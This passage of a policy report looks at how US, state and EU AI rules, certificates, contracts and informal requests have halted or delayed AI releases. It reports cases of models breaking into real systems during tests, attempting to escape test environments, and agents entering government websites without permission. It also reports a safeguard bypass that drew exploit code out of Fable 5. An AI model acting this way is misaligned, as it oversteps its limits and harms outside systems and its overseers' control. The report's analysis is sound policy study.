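It is also hard to track which systems agencies have stopped using. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), an agency lists a retired use in its next annual inventory and can leave it out of later ones.

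### Legal defences in Texas and Colorado

Some states encourage companies to follow the frameworks by offering protection in court to those that do. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging suicide or intentionally discriminating against a protected group.

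Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and only after giving the company 60 days to cure the violation. If the company doesn't cure it, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court finds curable, or $80,000 to $200,000 for one it finds uncurable. The attorney general can also seek an injunction, so a court could order a company to stop offering a system. But the attorney general can't seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

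The defence is in section 552.105 of Texas's Business and Commerce Code. A company isn't liable if it discovers its violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile, the 2024 supplement to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework, which would presumably include ISO/IEC 42001. A company can also use the defence without following any framework if it discovers the violation through its own testing or someone's complaint, so the reference to NIST adds less protection than it may seem.

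The law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. If NIST weakened the profile, the defence would become easier to use in Texas without a vote by the state legislature.

The CV firm would rarely need this defence, because unequal results alone don't prove intent to discriminate under the Texas Act. Selecting women at 0.70 times the rate of men wouldn't be enough to violate the Act, though federal discrimination law could still apply.

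Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have relied on the frameworks much more. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for a deployer's risk management programme. It also gave a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation while complying with either framework.

These provisions never took effect. On 14 May 2026, six weeks before the Act was due to apply, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) attributes the change partly to scrutiny from the federal government and from Polis. Elon Musk's company xAI had also sued to block the original Act, and the state's attorney general had agreed to delay enforcement.

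The law replacing the Colorado AI Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments. The law firm's detailed summary lists no defence based on the NIST or ISO framework.

Under the new law, the CV firm would have to tell employers about the program's known limitations and risks. An employer that rejected someone with the program's help would have to explain the decision within 30 days. The applicant could then ask for a human review, which the employer would have to provide if commercially reasonable. These requirements would not prevent the firm from selling the program.

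Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation first, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. Companies that knowingly or repeatedly break the law can lose this chance.

### Whether legal defences reward paperwork

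A critic could say that these defences reward companies for producing documents. NIST doesn't certify anyone, so a company judges for itself whether it follows the AI RMF. A court would then have to decide what "substantial" compliance with a list of voluntary outcomes means. Since NIST also lets an organisation accept a risk, the CV firm could keep selling the program at 0.70 and still claim to follow the framework. It might spend money on records to impress a judge that it should have spent on better training data.

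But without a defence, a company can have a reason not to look for faults. If the CV firm tests its program and finds a ratio of 0.70, a rejected applicant's lawyer may use that result against it, a risk the firm avoids by never running the test. Protecting companies that find their own violations makes testing less risky.

Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on what a company must do to qualify for the protection. Under Colorado's original defence, a company had to find the violation, cure it and follow a framework, so paperwork alone would not have been enough. The Texas defence is weaker because it requires the company to discover the violation but doesn't expressly require a cure.

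An older Ohio law is weaker still. Since 2018, it has given companies sued over a data breach a defence if their cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Companies can use this defence even if they didn't find the weakness before the attacker did.

The 60-day cure periods in Texas and Colorado reward companies for repairing faults, whether or not they follow a framework. But a company can leave a fault alone until the attorney general writes to it, which for a biased hiring program might take years or never happen. A defence for faults that companies discover themselves at least encourages them to look earlier.

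Little is known about how companies respond to these defences, because Colorado's never applied and the Texas one is less than a year old. The federal deadline in April is a rough comparison, because it also attached a consequence to risk management practices. Agencies responded by dropping some systems and relabelling others, and companies seeking a legal defence would probably do both.

### Published safety frameworks in California and New York

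California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to keep their own promises rather than offering them a defence. It has applied since 1 January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it incorporates national and international standards. The law doesn't require any particular standard, so a developer could mention the AI RMF in one vague sentence. But if a developer promised in its framework to keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and then lost it, the attorney general could seek a penalty.

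The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest developer these duties cover. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law gives the state no power to approve or block a release.

New York came closer to a law that could block a release. The version of the RAISE Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged that risk first, but the attorney general could have challenged its judgement.

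Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act closer to California's law. The amended Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act's own standard

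In Europe, standards can have legal effects that no American state gives them, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not have those effects. CEN adopted it in March 2026, which gave standards bodies in 34 countries until September to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Slovenia published its version in May. The obligation applies only to the standards bodies, and companies remain free to ignore the standard.

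Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001 get no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because it isn't a harmonised standard. The Commission normally requests harmonised standards, and they explain which parts of the law each of their clauses supports. The European foreword to ISO/IEC 42001 mentions neither a Commission request nor the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 also serves a different purpose from the AI Act, because it supports objectives that the organisation sets for itself. Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system designed to ensure compliance with the Act. That quality management system must include procedures for monitoring the AI system after release and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 only requires the organisation to work out and document its reporting obligations.

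CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, are therefore preparing a separate standard, prEN 18286, on quality management under the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is responsible for it and also handled the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. The "pr" marks it as a draft, which went out for public enquiry in October 2025 so that national standards bodies could comment and vote. The standard can create a presumption of compliance only after CEN and CENELEC approve a final text and the EU cites it.

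Even then, the presumption would cover only the provider's quality management, not the whole product. If the CV firm followed prEN 18286 perfectly but trained its program on biased data, it could still break Article 10. An authority could also challenge the presumption with evidence. ISO/IEC 42001 would still help the firm prepare, since the firm would already have many of the necessary records and procedures.

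### Procurement, certificates and insurance

A customer can stop using a product more easily than a regulator can remove it from the market, if the contract allows it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, introduced a contract clause for AI in autumn 2026. The clause took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers could use it sooner and could also add it to existing contracts.

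*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government test a large language model for bias, truthfulness and safety and suspend its use at any time. A June draft had allowed suspension until the contractor satisfactorily addressed any performance issues. The final wording gives the government more freedom but the contractor less assurance that fixing the fault will end the suspension.

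The contractor doesn't need permission to make a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards, increases bias or makes its answers less reliable, but it must report the change within seven days. If the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order.

The AI RMF has had little influence on GSA's AI contract clause. The June draft borrowed from the framework to define roles such as model developer, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. In the final version, a subcontractor's duties depend on whether it handles government data. The government can suspend a model whether or not its developer follows the AI RMF.

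Private customers can put similar terms in their contracts. Microsoft's supplier assurance programme accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certification as one form of evidence from suppliers of AI systems. A bank buying the CV program could require the firm to hold a certificate that covers the program, and reserve the right to end the contract if the certifier suspended the certificate. The firm would have a financial reason to correct any nonconformities. If the bank accounted for half its sales, losing the bank could matter more to the firm than most of the fines described above.

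Such a contract protects the bank only if it requires the right certificate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. Customers also tend to demand protection for themselves, so rejected job applicants may benefit only if the bank fears a lawsuit.

Insurers can also put pressure on AI companies by charging more or refusing cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose insurer adopts this wording may need separate cover, and the new insurer can ask how the company manages its AI.

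The company AIUC insures AI agents and has developed its own standard for them, AIUC-1. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' association AICPA have announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 certification with an examination of a company's security controls. The offering includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. An insurer has an interest in accurate tests because it pays when something goes wrong. But a company can generally release an AI product without insurance unless a customer or a law requires it.

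### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House has asked leading AI companies to accept outside auditors but has not made this a legal requirement. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

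The Accord set no deadlines at first. The companies agreed them with the administration's AI task force in December, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to monitor the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
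| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are partly meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such access happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in July. The companies will presumably write the minimum standards themselves, since the standards are called "internal".

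Stan notes that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and then release several models before receiving the first report.

The published deadlines mention neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001. A company could base its controls on either, and might hire its existing ISO/IEC 42001 certifier as its auditor. But a certification audit would be a poor substitute for examining the models.

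Desai criticises the Accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could meet the commitment by giving experts full access to its models for six months, and another by paying a firm to review controls that the firm had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. The criticism is still fair, because the Gujarat experiment showed how much an auditor's findings can depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

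An auditor hired under the Accord can't stop a release. As Desai describes the process, the auditor reports the risk, and the developer decides whether the risk calls for more testing, a correction or limits on the release. An independent board committee oversees the findings and the company's response. The board could order managers to delay a model, so an auditor could influence the decision by taking a serious problem to the committee. But the directors also answer to shareholders, who may want the model released.

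The Accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. A company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments might face legal action for misleading customers or investors. But a company that admitted it had not hired an auditor could continue to release models, though it would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

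## AI releases halted or delayed so far, and on whose authority

Since 2023, governments and companies have withdrawn or held back several well-known AI products. In the cases below, none of them cited the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Act as the reason. Governments used privacy law, export controls and informal requests, while companies mostly cited their own tests and safety policies.

| Date | What stopped or slowed | Who decided | Reason given | How long |
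| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | Italy's data protection authority | Privacy law | 4 weeks |
| June 2023 | EU launch of Google's chatbot Bard | Google, after the Irish privacy regulator raised concerns | Privacy law | About a month |
| June 2024 | EU launch of Meta AI | Meta, after a request from the Irish regulator | Privacy law | About 9 months |
| June 2024 | Apple Intelligence on EU iPhones | Apple | The EU's Digital Markets Act | About 5 months behind the US |
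| January 2025 | DeepSeek in Italy | Italy's data protection authority | Privacy law | No end date set |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | OpenAI | More safety tests | Under 4 weeks |
| January 2026 | Grok's editing of photos of real people | X | Sexual images made without consent | No end date set |
| April 2026 | General release of Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Hacking ability | 2 months, until a similar model with more safeguards |
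| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Export controls | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| June 2026 | Broad release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Security | 13 days |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Anthropic | Models had broken into real systems | Brief for in-house tests |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Hacking ability | At least 3 weeks |
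| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Risk of unauthorised actions | No end date announced |
| November 2026 | A new Anthropic model | Anthropic | Inadequate safeguards | At least 6 weeks |
| By December 2026 | Cryptography research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Reported request from the National Security Agency | National security | The companies announced no pause |

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

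The US government issued the clearest veto in the table, although it has no law requiring approval of AI models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

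The department used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The bureau can act quickly because it doesn't need other departments to agree. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that this letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required.

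According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says it repeated the work with weaker models, including some from competitors, and that they found the same vulnerabilities and could all write the exploit.

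If that is right, the shutdown did little to keep the technique from attackers, who could have used another model. But the account comes from Anthropic, which wanted access to its product restored. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders have had little from the government to compare with Anthropic's account.

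Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, perhaps because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over who else could have Mythos 5.

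This involved NIST but not its AI RMF. When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing such risks was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with CAISI having thought the old safeguards bad enough to justify a shutdown. Kessler didn't say what the assessment had found. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, saying only that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

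### Whether export controls can stop a release again

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Such a "deemed export" requires a "release" of the technology itself. Fable 5's users send it questions and get answers, but they don't see its weights or code. The bureau has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

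The department could reply that answers are enough to copy a model. In distillation, a developer asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the export rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that the rules should treat the laborious copying of a model the same way.

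The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied its restriction to all foreigners. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court had little time to rule on them while they were in force.

Even if the courts accepted the theory, export controls would be an unreliable way to stop a release. They restrict foreigners' access, and Fable 5 disappeared from the American market only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Other developers now have a reason to build such a check, having seen what happened to Anthropic.

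Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also warned that if everyone had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases by leading developers would stop, since no company can make its safeguards impossible to bypass. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale considers how much ability the bypass unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

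### Requests that companies find hard to refuse

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model was about as capable as Mythos. The request didn't concern any known fault.

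OpenAI's own policy would have allowed a wider launch, because the model did not reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company still complied with the government, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the group at around 20 and reports that the government approved each one, whereas OpenAI says only that it shared the partners' names with the government. CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

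The White House denies that it approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. This is legally correct. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, President Trump's order of 2 June expressly disclaims any power to require licences or clearance for AI models. It instead sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release.

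But OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily and that its chief executive had resisted. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary route. A request backed by such a threat can work much like a veto. It is also harder to challenge than a veto, because the company has formally made its own decision and there is no order for a court to review.

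OpenAI said that this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undermine the president's strategy for winning the AI race.

The standard the government now applies is unclear. It finished the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.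 The AI Act's procedures are public, though they are slow and in places ambiguous.

The National Security Agency (NSA) may have made a similar request about research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times story of 3 December, which says the agency feared AI was getting close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography work and leave anything further to a small team in close contact with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime".

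In their joint statement of 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The NSA has since disputed the reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Restricting access is close to part of what the agency reportedly wanted, so the companies may have partly satisfied it without stopping the research.

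### European privacy and platform law

At the end of March 2023, before European regulators had the AI Act's stronger powers, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on so much personal data, had not told people about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding a fuller privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check.

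The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under the GDPR, a regulator can ban a company from processing personal data, and a chatbot can hardly run without doing so. The order against ChatGPT worked quickly, and OpenAI could fix the problems it identified in a month. But the order did not address other dangers ChatGPT might pose, and a regulator could not use the GDPR against a model merely because it was good at hacking.

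The Garante's January 2025 order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had less effect on the company. DeepSeek's operators told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had also published its models' weights, and the order could not stop people from using the copies they had downloaded.

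Companies have also postponed EU launches before anyone ordered them to. Google postponed Bard in June 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information. Google launched Bard a month later with more controls for users. In June 2024 Meta postponed Meta AI after the same regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Meta released a limited version in March 2025.

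Apple withheld Apple Intelligence from iPhones in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. That explanation may be true, but Apple was in dispute with the European Commission over the law and had an interest in showing Europeans what they lost because of regulation.

X restricted Grok's image generation before the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026. In early January, people were using Grok to make sexual images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. X first limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked all access to Grok, which they restored within weeks.

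That case therefore can't have caused X's first changes, although the Commission had already told X to preserve documents about Grok, and Britain's regulator had opened its own investigation. It is hard to separate the regulators' effects from one another and from the effect of the public outcry. The fix was incomplete, since reporters could still get Grok to produce such images in early February.

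### Delays that companies chose

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, that attackers could have used the same skills if everyone had access.

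A footnote in the card adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and the automation of research, and it judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. So Anthropic's best-known decision to hold back a model came from its managers' judgement about a danger that their formal thresholds didn't cover. This flexibility helped in April, but it also allows managers to do no more than the policy requires.

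OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra followed its written policy more closely. In August 2026 the company slowed the release to run extra tests because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. The tests showed that it had. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and launched the model on 3 September. It restricted the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

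Crossing the threshold therefore changed the conditions of the release and delayed it by a few weeks. OpenAI had also delayed its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and released it that August.

On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain did not say in that statement where the bar was or by how much the model missed it.

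In the latest delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company was putting off a new model for six weeks, and possibly longer if its safeguards were not good enough by January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company's classifiers for detecting misuse did not yet meet the standard it thought the model needed. At present only people inside Anthropic can hold it to its January test, but Amodei wants Congress to consider letting a federal centre decide when developers must pause.

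Both companies could have earned more by releasing sooner, which is some evidence that they were sincere. But the companies announced the delays themselves, and a company can benefit from saying that its model is too powerful to release, especially when it is selling shares or lobbying for a particular law. Amodei has said that Anthropic's restraint is partly meant to push competitors towards the same practices.

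### Pauses in testing and training

Holding back a release does not stop a developer from using the model. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems, the first such review Anthropic had held. In August the company disclosed a stronger model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. Its staff were already using it heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model from customers does little to reduce the risk that it misbehaves inside the company.

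The break-ins of July 2026 led to pauses at this earlier stage. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own records. On 23 July it found signs that its models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this partly to a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator, which left test machines connected to the internet although the models had been told they were not.

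Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its in-house tests briefly and its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, some of those exercises were still suspended until staff could review them or update the monitoring. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

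After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In September it paused the training of its most advanced models again, after finding that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. It set no date for resuming and said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards.

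These pauses dealt with the danger sooner than any release gate could have, because the harm happened during testing. They also depended on the companies noticing the harm. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

### Cases that never become public

A list like this one omits most decisions to halt or delay an AI release. If the firm with the CV-sorting program cancelled a launch because the program selected too few women, it would have no reason to tell anyone. Outsiders learn of even a large developer's delay only if the company had announced a launch date or chooses to explain itself. They know about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report.

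Companies also choose which reasons to publish. A company might cite safety concerns for a delay partly caused by a shortage of computing power, or blame regulation when the product wasn't ready. It might also give a commercial reason for a decision that its lawyers had forced on it.

A framework can influence a decision even if the announcement doesn't mention it. Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so some of the checks that led to its delays may have been part of its certified procedures. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the AI Act's Code of Practice, which commits them not to release a model whose systemic risk they find unacceptable. The Mythos system card mentions a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which defines catastrophic risk for regulatory purposes. Managers deciding whether to postpone a model presumably considered these obligations, along with the risk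 of bad publicity and lawsuits.

Surveys of companies' internal reviews could reveal some of the missing cases, but a count of blocked projects alone would be hard to interpret. A review committee that blocks nothing may be useless, or it may be so strict that staff fix their products before submitting them. A useful survey would record how many projects the committee examined, how many it stopped or changed, and how many of the stopped ones the company later launched. It would also need answers from product teams, since the people who run the reviews have a reason to exaggerate their influence.

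The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 work mainly through private decisions and confidential audits, so they could have stopped many releases without any public record. A formal order from the AI Office would be much harder to miss, because the office has to publish its decisions on breaches.
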